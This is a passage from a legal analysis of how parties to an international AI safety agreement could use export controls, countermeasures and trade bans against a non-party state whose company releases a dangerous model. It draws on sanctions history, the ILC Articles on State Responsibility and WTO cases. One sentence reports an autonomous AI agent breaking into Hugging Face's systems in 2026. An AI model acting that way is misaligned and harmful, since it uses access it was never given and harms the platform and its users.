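The United States briefly planned to apply such conditions to much of the world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement to many more countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it was meant to give destinations and companies access to the most advanced American chips and models if they accepted certain safety and security measures. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but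 the Trump administration rescinded it that month, so its effectiveness was never tested. The rule is still the closest precedent for making access to chips conditional on safeguards.

The main changes in 2026 concerned China. Since January, officials have reviewed applications to sell NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips there case by case, instead of refusing them by default, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the policy applies only to chips with a total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, below 21,000.

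According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a sale also requires certification that the United States has a sufficient supply of the chip, that a third party there has tested its performance and security, and that there are checks on customers and remote users. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the Chinese buyer to have its own compliance procedures. None of these conditions requires the buyer to evaluate or register an AI model.

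These controls depend on the chip, its destination and the buyer, not on whether a country has joined an AI agreement. A party state that wanted to deny chips to F because N had not joined would have to add that ground to its own export rules.

### Sales by foreign companies

American controls also cover some sales between foreign buyers and sellers. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software for a Chinese customer. The sale needs an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States. The January policy did not relax this restriction. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to send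 the same chips to China from abroad still face a presumption of denial.

American chip controls also cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Quartz (2026) reports that American guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed a licence requirement dating from November 2023. The requirement applies to sales of advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even if that company operates in a third country. The guidance addressed concerns that Chinese AI companies were obtaining chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. If a party state adopted a similar rule for N, F could not avoid it by opening a subsidiary in a neighbouring country.

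Other governments have long objected to controls that follow technology across borders. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. The European Community protested that the origin of a technology does not give a state authority over people who use it abroad. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its goods despite the ban, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. Chip makers today have less freedom to resist such controls because they depend on American software and tools.

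### Secondary sanctions and blocking statutes

A *secondary sanction* penalises a third party for dealing with the target. A party state that forbids its own banks to handle F's payments is imposing a primary sanction. It adds a secondary sanction if it also threatens to exclude banks in neutral countries for handling them. The United States adopted laws of this kind against Cuba, Iran and Libya in 1996, and after leaving the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 it again threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran.

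The main objection is that such laws exceed a state's jurisdiction. A state may normally regulate conduct on its territory, conduct by its nationals, and some foreign conduct that seriously affects it or threatens its security. A French company's sale of machines to Iran for euros seems to fall outside all three categories. The United States can reply that it is merely choosing not to do business with companies that trade with its adversaries.

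That reply is convincing when a company only loses access to the American market, which resembles retorsion, but not when a prosecutor seeks a fine, because a fine presupposes that American law applied to the company. Prosecutors therefore look for a connection with the United States. When the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba, the case was based on dollar payments that had passed through American banks.

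A *blocking statute* forbids companies to obey another state's sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 and in 2018 extended it to the renewed American sanctions on Iran. It prohibits EU companies from complying with the listed American laws, makes foreign judgments based on them unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue for their losses. The European Commission can permit a company to comply if refusing would cause serious damage. China issued comparable rules in 2021.

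Blocking statutes expose companies to legal risk at home without removing the risk they face abroad. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project in 2018 despite the EU's statute. In a 2021 case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. If N passed a similar law, a cloud provider with business in both N and a party state might have to choose which government to disobey.

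### The American sanctions on India and Pakistan

In 1998 the United States imposed sanctions on India for testing nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May, and on Pakistan for doing so on 28 and 30 May. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits such tests for most of its members, but neither country had ever joined, so the tests did not breach it. The Security Council condemned the tests but imposed no sanctions.

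The legal basis was the Glenn Amendment, an American statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* explains that the president had to impose sanctions "forthwith" on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that detonated a nuclear device. Congress took the definition from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967. Congress could use this definition without claiming that the treaty bound India or Pakistan, because it was deciding only when American benefits would stop. A state party to an AI safety regime could likewise pass a law ending chip sales to any country whose companies release unevaluated models.

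The Glenn Amendment required the United States to take these steps:

- end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food;
- stop arms sales and military financing;
- refuse government credits and loan guarantees;
- oppose loans from international financial institutions;
- forbid American banks to lend to the two governments, except for food purchases;
- ban exports of specified sensitive goods and technology.

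President Clinton ordered the sanctions on India on 13 May and those on Pakistan on 30 May. This was the first use of the law, and the administration did not announce the details until 18 June. The United States mostly withheld new benefits and kept its existing commitments. It honored transactions that the Export-Import Bank had approved and other binding credit commitments, but suspended arms deliveries to India that it had already approved.

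The sanctions had ambitious aims. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) lists demands that both countries stop testing, sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, not deploy nuclear weapons, and stop producing material for them. Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott held talks with the two governments over sixteen months, according to South Asian Voices.

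Other governments partly supported the sanctions. Morrow and Carriere count fourteen countries that suspended aid, though only Japan's cuts were large, including $1.2 billion in development loans to India. The G-7 countries also opposed new non-humanitarian loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where the United States had less than 18 percent of the votes. But no other country adopted similar controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) acknowledged.

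India could absorb the damage. It lost $51.3 million in American aid in 1998, and its net capital inflow from April to June was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to roughly one percent of its economy. It then raised over $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad. Pakistan had already lost its American aid in 1990 under an earlier nuclear law, but unlike India it relied on IMF loans that were paid out quickly. Morrow and Carriere conclude that the overall effect was modest for India and sizeable for Pakistan.

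The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) gives lower figures for the American measures alone. Using an economic model, the Commission estimated that reimposing them would cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States $161 million. It warned that the effects of the sanctions were difficult to separate from those of other causes, such as Pakistan's austerity measures and Japan's aid cuts.

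Congress began to ease the sanctions within two months. On 14 July 1998 it exempted farm credits, in time for American farmers to compete for a Pakistani wheat order that closed the next day. The Glenn Amendment had no procedure for ending sanctions, so each further step needed legislation. In October 1998 Congress allowed the president to waive many of the measures for a year, and in October 1999 it allowed him to waive all of them indefinitely.

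Controls on arms and sensitive technology lasted longest. President Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, citing national security. The sanctions had lasted about three years and four months. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) reported that Pakistan still faced an aid ban over its 1999 military coup and that Congress voted in October to let the president waive it.

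The United States achieved little of what it had demanded. Clinton cited Indian and Pakistani commitments on further testing when he announced the first waivers. But neither country signed the test-ban treaty while the sanctions lasted, and neither gave up its weapons or joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the United States and other nuclear suppliers opened civilian nuclear trade to India, though it still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Morrow and Carriere caution that Washington eased the sanctions too quickly to test whether they could change policy. But the Glenn Amendment was already in force when India and Pakistan carried out their tests, so the threat of sanctions had failed to prevent them.

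## Countermeasures against a state that breaks a duty

Retorsion lets a state withhold only what it does not owe. A party state that has promised State N computing capacity in a treaty needs a countermeasure to stop supplying it, and may take one only if N has committed an internationally wrongful act. The rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission (2001) adopted. The Articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them in December 2001, but international courts have treated many of them as statements of customary law.

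### The conditions, article by article

Article 22 excuses a countermeasure for as long as it meets the conditions in the later articles. The countermeasure suspends performance of a duty, but the duty stays in force. Article 22 excuses the breach only towards the wrongdoing state. If the treaty promised N and a neutral neighbour capacity from one shared data centre, a party state that shut the centre down would still breach its duty to the neighbour. A company that merely lost customers because of the shutdown could not claim a breach unless it had rights of its own.

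Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only to press the wrongdoer to stop the breach and repair the injury, as it is already obliged to do. The acting state temporarily suspends one of its own duties and, as far as possible, chooses a measure that lets it resume performance later. The suspended duty need not resemble the one the wrongdoer broke. A party state could in principle answer N's failure to control a dangerous model by suspending a fishing agreement, but a measure connected with computing would be easier to defend as necessary and proportionate.

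Article 50 lists duties that no countermeasure may affect. They include the ban on threatening or using force, the protection of fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, and other peremptory norms, which are rules so basic that states cannot set them aside even by agreement. A party state could not cut off computing services that N's hospitals need to keep patients alive. It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives, so it could not hack N's embassy to learn what N knew about Company F's model. But it could expel N's ambassador, because international law lets a state expel diplomats without giving a reason.

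A state that takes a countermeasure also remains bound by any procedure the two states have for settling the dispute. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft and defended this as a countermeasure. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and in 2020 the ICJ held that the Council could hear the complaint despite that defence. Some treaties go further and replace countermeasures with their own system, as the World Trade Organization's treaties do for breaches of its rules.

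Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The test covers the principles in dispute as well as the money lost. In 1978 France refused to let the American airline Pan Am change to smaller aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal found this harsher response not clearly disproportionate, because the dispute involved a principle that mattered to American air agreements with many other countries.

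Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, in breach of a 1977 treaty, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water through its own territory. The ICJ held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate, because Hungary's breach did not justify depriving it of a fair share of a river that belonged to both countries.

Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the wrongdoer to meet its obligations, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The injured state may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for instance by freezing the wrongdoer's bank deposits before they leave the country. Once the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures, unless the wrongdoer fails to cooperate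 with the court in good faith. Article 53 requires the injured state to end its countermeasures as soon as the wrongdoer has stopped the breach and made reparation.

### Pressure without punishment

A state may not use countermeasures to punish another state, because states are equals and none has the authority to punish another. A state that takes a countermeasure is also judging its own case. The Articles allow this self-help because an injured state often has no court to turn to. The Commission also dropped an earlier proposal to recognise "international crimes" of states, and international law does not allow punitive damages against them.

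A party state therefore could not fine N. It could claim compensation for damage it had suffered, but not an extra sum to deter N or other outsiders. It also could not punish N by keeping a treaty suspended for another year after N had complied. If N stored government data on servers in the party state, that state might be allowed to block access temporarily, but not to erase the data, because the loss would be permanent.

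The limit also governs what the party states may ask for. A state in breach must stop the breach and make reparation, and it may have to give assurances that it will not repeat it. It does not have to join a treaty. The party states could offer to accept N's accession to the AI agreement as a sufficient assurance, but if N adopted effective safeguards of its own, they could not keep a countermeasure in place to make it sign. Countermeasures are thus poorly suited to achieving universal membership, which many supporters of an AI agreement would want.

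### Whose breach it is

A countermeasure also requires a breach by the state itself. The Articles attribute to a state the conduct of its organs, such as its ministries, army and courts, and Article 4 applies even when the organ acts through software. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) concludes that a state whose organ fields an AI cyber weapon is responsible for what the weapon does, regardless of who or what carried out the individual action. If N's army used F's model to attack a party state's power grid, N could not avoid responsibility by blaming the model.

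F is a private company, and the Articles attribute a private actor's conduct to the state only in limited situations:

- N's law gives F governmental powers, such as deciding who may cross the border, and F acts in that capacity (Article 5).
- F acts on N's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). The ICJ requires effective control over the particular operation, so owning shares in F or subsidising it would not be enough.
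- N acknowledges F's conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11). Iran did this in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the American embassy and decided to prolong it. A speech by N's president praising F's engineers would fall well short.

None of these applies to F's release, so the party states must rely on N's own failure of care. A panel of jurists drew the same distinction for the League of Nations after gunmen in Greece killed an Italian general, Enrico Tellini, and members of his Albanian border commission in 1923. The panel said that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals.

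Druzin and colleagues read the duty to protect life as requiring continuous supervision of private developers. On that reading, N could be in breach simply because no official was watching F. But the party states would have to defend that reading before relying on it, so it is safer to show that N ignored a particular danger.

It can be hard to tell whether a government is backing a company. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes separate findings on which state's system carried out a cyber operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, since proof of one does not establish the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how treaty members could check on one another, treats government backing for a corporate violation as an open problem. It suggests reporting requirements as a partial answer, because a host government can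 reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory before an international inspector does. N has not accepted such a requirement, so its silence about F would prove little.

Attribution also affects what countermeasure a party state may take. The state must keep its response proportionate to N's omission, which may be much less serious than what people later do with the model. It must also direct the countermeasure at N. F may suffer as a result, as Air France would have in 1978, but F may have rights that N's breach does not remove.

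Arbitrators faced this problem after Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar. American corn syrup producers sued under the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against American breaches of that agreement. Three tribunals rejected the defence between 2007 and 2009. Two of them held that a countermeasure against a state cannot defeat rights that belong to the investor. A party state that seized F's data centre to pressure N could therefore still owe F compensation under an investment treaty.

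### Measures by states that were not injured

The Articles reserve countermeasures for the injured state. Under Article 42, a state is normally injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, or if the duty was owed to a group or to all states and the breach specially affects it. Article 48 lets other states invoke the breach of a duty owed to all, or of a duty that protects a common interest of a group they belong to. Whether these other states can also suspend their own treaties with the wrongdoer is one of the most disputed questions in this field.

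An earlier draft of the Articles would have allowed states not directly injured by a breach to take countermeasures. After governments objected, the Commission replaced the provision with Article 54, which preserves these states' right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether those include countermeasures. The Commission considered state practice sparse and limited to a few states, and found no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures in such cases.

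Most of the supporting practice comes from western governments. In 1981 the United States and several European countries suspended landing rights for the Polish airline after Poland imposed martial law, ignoring the notice periods in their aviation treaties. In 1982 the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand banned Argentine imports at Britain's request after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands. The United States broke off air services with South Africa over apartheid in 1986. Britain did the same to Yugoslavia in 1998, during the repression in Kosovo. It had first planned to give the year's notice that its treaty required, but then said President Milošević had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record.

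On other occasions governments avoided claiming such a right. The Netherlands cited a fundamental change of circumstances when it stopped treaty payments to Suriname in 1982 after a violent crackdown there. The European Community gave the same reason for suspending its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1991. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the ICJ held that only the states that were victims of Nicaragua's alleged support for foreign rebels could have taken countermeasures, and that the United States, as a third state, could not. Supporters of collective measures reply that the Court was mainly concerned with the use of force and did not consider breaches of duties owed to all.

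Supporters also argue that a duty owed to everyone is of little use if only a weak victim may enforce it. Opponents, who have included China, Russia and many developing countries, fear that the power would in practice belong to a few strong states, each deciding for itself when a breach had occurred. The disagreement already extends to cyber operations. In 2019 Estonia argued that states may take countermeasures to support the victim of such an operation, while France said that international law does not allow collective countermeasures.

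Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 produced the largest body of practice so far. Western countries froze roughly $300 billion in Russian assets, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court*, and about two-thirds of that was at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. Russia had not attacked any of these countries, but aggression breaches a duty owed to all. The G7 governments said they would keep the assets frozen until Russia ended the war and paid for the damage, which is close to the purpose that Article 49 allows.

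The practice is weaker evidence of a customary right to third-party countermeasures than its scale suggests. If central bank immunity protects assets only from courts, which is disputed, the freeze broke no duty and did not need to be justified as a countermeasure. The European Union also gave a different ground for prohibiting transfers of the Russian central bank's assets in December 2025, a threat to its own economic stability. According to The Insider's *Russia’s central bank files lawsuit in Luxembourg*, the regulation keeps the freeze in place as long as giving Russia the money would threaten "serious economic difficulties" in the Union. Under Article 53, the end of a countermeasure would depend on Russia's compliance, not on the Union's economy. A government that defends its conduct on other grounds does little to establish a customary right to take countermeasures.

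Russia's central bank is challenging the freeze in a European court on grounds of sovereign immunity, property rights and access to justice, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU’s Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court* (2026). In October 2026 the EU's General Court allowed twelve member states, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to take part in the case, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ* (2026). Russia has also retaliated through its own courts. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear has sued the central bank in Belgium to block the ruling.

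Spending the assets would be harder to justify than freezing them, because a government can release frozen money but cannot easily recover money that Ukraine has spent. An essay in Just Security argues that states could still lawfully transfer the money to Ukraine as a countermeasure to induce Russia to end its aggression. Supporters can answer the objection by arguing that Russia owes Ukraine compensation anyway, and that Article 49 requires reversibility only as far as possible. In December 2025 the EU set aside its plan to use the assets and decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, for a practical reason. The Independent's *Moscow considers central bank’s huge $232B lawsuit against Euroclear over seized assets* (2026) reports that the EU had failed to convince Belgium that it would be safe from Russian retaliation.

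The precedent would help the parties to an AI agreement only a little. The General Assembly condemned Russia's aggression by 141 votes to 5 in March 2022, but no court or UN body has found that lax supervision of an AI developer breaches a duty owed to all. A party state not specially affected by F's model could demand that N act, but it is uncertain whether it could lawfully suspend a treaty.

### The case from evidence to end

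On the original facts, N has broken no duty, so no party state may take countermeasures against it. Suppose that State P, a party to the regime, downloads F's weights and finds that the model gives substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. P sends the results to N's government on 1 March, and N does nothing. In April a group in P downloads the model from F's website and tries to make the pathogen, but the police stop the group.

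P has evidence that the risk is grave, that N knew of it and that N did not act. Because of the plot, P also has a good claim to be specially affected. It should keep the download records, since N will argue that the group could have found a copy elsewhere. A state cannot always get such evidence without the developer's help. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned which models were responsible when OpenAI came forward five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If F kept silent and N did not question it, P might never connect an attack with the model.

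In its demand, P should state what N did wrong and what N must now do. P can ask N to order F to stop selling access and distributing the weights. It can also ask N to warn other governments and to assure P that it will act on such warnings in future. P cannot demand that N recall every copy or sign the AI agreement.

If N refuses, P offers talks and notifies N that deliveries under their computing treaty will stop on a given date. The Articles set no fixed waiting period. If the treaty provides for arbitration of the dispute, P remains bound by that procedure throughout.

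P then suspends the computing capacity it owes N. It should start with capacity for training advanced models and keep supplying N's hospitals and weather service. This looks proportionate to a failure that could have led to mass deaths, and P can restore the supply within days. Closing P's airspace to N's airlines as well would be harder to justify, because the plot failed and a narrower measure was available. If the warning N ignored had only been about a model that helps people write fraudulent emails, even suspending all training capacity might be excessive.

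Suppose that in June N orders F to take down the weights and stop selling access, and gives the assurance that P requested. If N also pays any compensation it owes, P must resume deliveries, even though copies of the model are still circulating and N remains outside the AI agreement. P may still use retorsion.

### If the finding of breach is wrong

A state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk, and an honest mistake about the breach does not excuse it. A tribunal might later find that P's tests were flawed and that the model gave no more help than a textbook. Or it might find that N's regulator had studied P's warning carefully and had reasonable grounds to reject it. In either case, N would have broken no duty, so P would have been in breach of the computing treaty from the first missed delivery.

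In a 1995 agreement, Greece promised not to object if its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under a provisional name. Greece objected to the country's admission to NATO in 2008, and later argued that this was a countermeasure against breaches of the agreement. In 2011 the ICJ found only one breach by the neighbour, the use of a banned symbol, which had ended in 2004. The court was not persuaded that Greece had objected to stop the symbol's use, and held that Greece had broken its promise.

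P would have to resume deliveries and compensate N for its losses, including the cost of renting replacement capacity. N would now be the injured state. If P refused, N could demand performance, give notice and suspend a duty it owed to P.

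## Trade bans on AI from states outside the agreement

A party state can close its market to AI from State N without accusing N of any breach, but the ban must comply with the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members have promised not to exclude one another's goods, or many of one another's services, without a recognised reason. The AI agreement cannot cancel that promise to N. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, when two states share only one of two conflicting treaties, that treaty governs their relations. Of the two, N shares only the WTO agreement with the party states.

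### Three treaties that restrict trade with outsiders

The strictest precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer. Its *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme) required parties to ban imports of the first listed substances from non-parties as of 1 January 1990, and exports to them as of 1 January 1993. Parties also had to list products containing the substances and ban imports of those products from non-parties. They may not provide new subsidies or insurance for exports of equipment that would help a non-party produce the substances, though technology that reduces emissions is exempt.

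Under paragraph 8, parties may trade with a non-party if their joint meeting determines that it complies fully with the Protocol's controls and has submitted data to prove it. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2000* (2000) uses the term "complying country" for such a state. The non-party must also comply with Article 4 itself, which means banning trade with other non-parties. Otherwise it could buy the substances from those states and resell them to the parties.

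Under paragraph 9, a state counts as a non-party for any substance whose controls it has not accepted. A state that joined early but rejected a later amendment is therefore a non-party for the substances added by that amendment. An AI agreement would need a similar rule if it added new tests as models became more capable.

The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, known as CITES, is more accommodating. It requires permits for trade in listed animals and plants, but Article X, as reproduced in InforMEA's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, lets a party accept comparable documents from a non-party's authorities if the documents substantially conform to the convention's requirements. Under a CITES resolution, parties should import captive-bred or artificially propagated specimens of some of the most endangered species from a non-party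 only after favourable advice from the convention's secretariat.

Article 4(5) of the 1989 Basel Convention forbids parties to export hazardous waste to non-parties or import it from them. Article 11 allows separate agreements with non-parties if their terms are "not less environmentally sound" than the convention's own, according to InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, and it trades waste with Canada and other wealthy countries under such agreements.

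Under a rule like Montreal's, Company F's ability to sell in party states would depend on N's conduct and on a decision by all the parties. Under a rule like the one in CITES, a party state might be able to let F sell there if N's own regulator issued a certificate. A rule like Basel's would require N to negotiate an agreement with each party state where F wanted to sell, or with several together.

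No WTO ruling has addressed a ban on trade with non-parties under any of these treaties. Almost every state has joined the Montreal Protocol, so few non-parties remain that could challenge its bans. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out a much more powerful potential challenger.

### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum safety standards and certify jurisdictions that had adopted them in law and could reliably enforce them. The IAIO would not certify companies or individual models. National regulators would supervise the companies, partly so that states with leading developers would not have to expose trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

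Under the proposal's example standard, each state would license the development of models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^25 operations, to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk.

The plan borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines but cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. IAIO members would pass laws barring AI products whose supply chains included any uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. F's model would be barred because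 N lacked a certificate, and so would any product that a company in a party state had built on it.

The proposal's most unusual option would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Members of an international agreement often leave enforcement to one another, because each loses trade by imposing a ban. Under this option, a member that kept buying from N would risk losing its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. The ban would then continue unless members acted together to change it. Trager and colleagues concede that setting up such a system would take more political will, and that the departure of one key state could reduce it to a weaker version or destroy it.

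That risk looks serious for AI because an import ban also hurts the importer, especially when the outsider makes the best product. If the United States stayed out, party states would have to give up the world's most capable models to enforce the ban, and their own companies would press them to leave the agreement.

The proposed ban is also very broad, covering goods "whose supply chains embody AI". This could include a car that contains no AI but whose designers used F's model. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced the same difficulty with goods made with ozone-depleting substances but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a banned solvent. Paragraph 4 of Article 4 required them to determine by 1994 whether they could ban such goods from non-parties. In Decision V/17, listed in UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties*, they concluded that a ban was not feasible at that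 stage. Inspectors would find the use of an AI model in a car's design at least as hard to detect as the use of a banned solvent.

### The case for the proposal in trade law, and what followed

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that, on first inspection, these restrictions are compatible with WTO law. They accept that trade law's coverage of AI is debatable, since no WTO agreement deals with AI specifically, but assume that it applies. They rely on the general exceptions for measures that protect life and health, the security exceptions, and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. That agreement lets states impose safety requirements on goods and encourages them to use international standards, which the IAIO could write.

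The last argument works only if the IAIO is open to every state. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body, its appeals court, refused to treat a regional agreement's definition as an international standard, partly because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. An AI standard from a closed group of like-minded states would meet the same objection.

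Later writers have taken up the idea but done little to develop its legal side. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and compares the IAIO's trade incentive with the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market. It suggests that a similar agreement could give other states a powerful reason to join if the leading AI states adopted it. The two schemes differ in an important way, however, because market access under the AI Act depends on whether the system complies, whereas under the IAIO it would depend on whether the system's home jurisdiction has a certificate. The treaty that the paper itself recommends relies on audits and pauses in development, and its listed provisions include no trade ban.

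Governments have not adopted the proposal either, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues concentrates on denying outsiders chips.

### Is access to a model a good or a service?

The WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and its General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. F's customers send requests over the internet to F's computers in N and receive answers, which looks like a service supplied across a border. WTO judges took that view of online betting in *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought after the United States stopped Antiguan betting companies from serving American customers. A robot containing F's model would be a good.

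The weights are harder to classify as a good or a service. Software on a disc is imported as a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether the same software is still a good when a customer downloads it. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on AI sanctions and trade law, describes an aircraft subsidy dispute in which the Appellate Body did not need to choose between the two categories because the relevant rule covered both. A panel hearing a complaint from N might have to choose, because the GATT generally forbids import bans on goods, while a state's main duties to open its services markets depend on what it has promised.

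### The duties that a ban would breach

*Most-favoured-nation treatment* means treating another WTO member's products no worse than "like" products from any other country. If a party state admits AI models from other party states but excludes those from a state that has not signed, it treats the non-signatory's services worse. For services, this duty applies even in sectors the party state never promised to open, unless it listed an exemption when it joined the WTO.

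Much then depends on whether the models are alike. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* suggests that AI products that undermine fundamental rights may be unlike those that do not, because consumers regard them differently. A party state could make the same argument about tested and untested models if it had evidence that customers cared about testing. The argument fails if two models have passed the same tests and differ only in what their home governments have signed.

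A party state could argue that strong oversight in a model's home country makes the model a different service in the eyes of customers. A case about tax havens leaves some room for this argument. Argentina had treated services from countries that did not exchange tax information worse than services from countries that did, and a panel found the two groups of services alike. In 2016 the Appellate Body overturned that finding because the panel had presumed likeness without properly comparing the services. The party state would still need to show that the oversight really differed, and N's failure to sign does not prove that.

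*Market access* is a separate duty. Article XI of the GATT generally prohibits import bans on goods. For services, Article XVI of the GATS restricts quotas only in sectors that a state has listed in its schedule of commitments. In *US–Gambling*, the United States argued that it had never meant to open its gambling market. The Appellate Body held in 2005 that the US entry for "other recreational services" included gambling, and it treated the US prohibition as a quota of zero.

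WTO members wrote most of their schedules in the 1990s, and many listed data processing and other computer services. These entries may cover AI even though the negotiators did not have chatbots in mind. In a 2009 case against China, the Appellate Body held that a commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered music sent over the internet, because the meaning of such general terms can change over time. If a party state had made no relevant commitment, N could still complain about most-favoured-nation treatment.

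### The general exceptions

A state that breaches these duties can still defend its measure under Article XX of the GATT or Article XIV of the GATS, which both cover measures necessary to protect public morals or human life or health. The state must first show that the measure serves one of the listed aims to the required degree. It must then show that it does not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Trade lawyers call this second requirement the *chapeau*, after the opening paragraph that contains it.

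To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim, and the harm to trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI safety to count as a very important aim, and they are probably right about dangers such as help with biological weapons. They think the restrictions would pass if they effectively reduced risk, but this is harder to establish than the importance of the aim.

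The United States passed the first stage in *US–Gambling*. The Appellate Body accepted that its laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order against dangers such as fraud, money laundering and gambling by children. Antigua objected that the United States should have held talks first, but the judges ruled that talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative measure. The United States failed the second stage because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies. A statute on horse racing appeared to let them take remote bets that foreign companies could not. By the same reasoning, a party state that let its own companies release untested models could not justify excluding F's.

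*Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* is optimistic about the public-morals defence. WTO judges give each society considerable freedom to define its own morals, and in 2014 they accepted European concern for seal welfare as a matter of public morals. But the chapter's conclusion assumes that the measure is necessary and that it satisfies the chapeau, a requirement the EU failed to meet in the seal case.

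### Shrimp, turtles and comparable protection

*US–Shrimp* is the most useful precedent for an AI agreement. A 1989 American law restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets endangered sea turtles. In practice, a country could be certified only if it required its boats to fit their nets with the same kind of turtle escape device that American boats used. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

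In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the law served a legitimate aim, the conservation of an exhaustible natural resource, but found several faults in how the United States applied it:

- It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, without asking whether a different one would protect turtles as well.
- It excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the approved device.
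- It negotiated seriously on turtle protection with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants.
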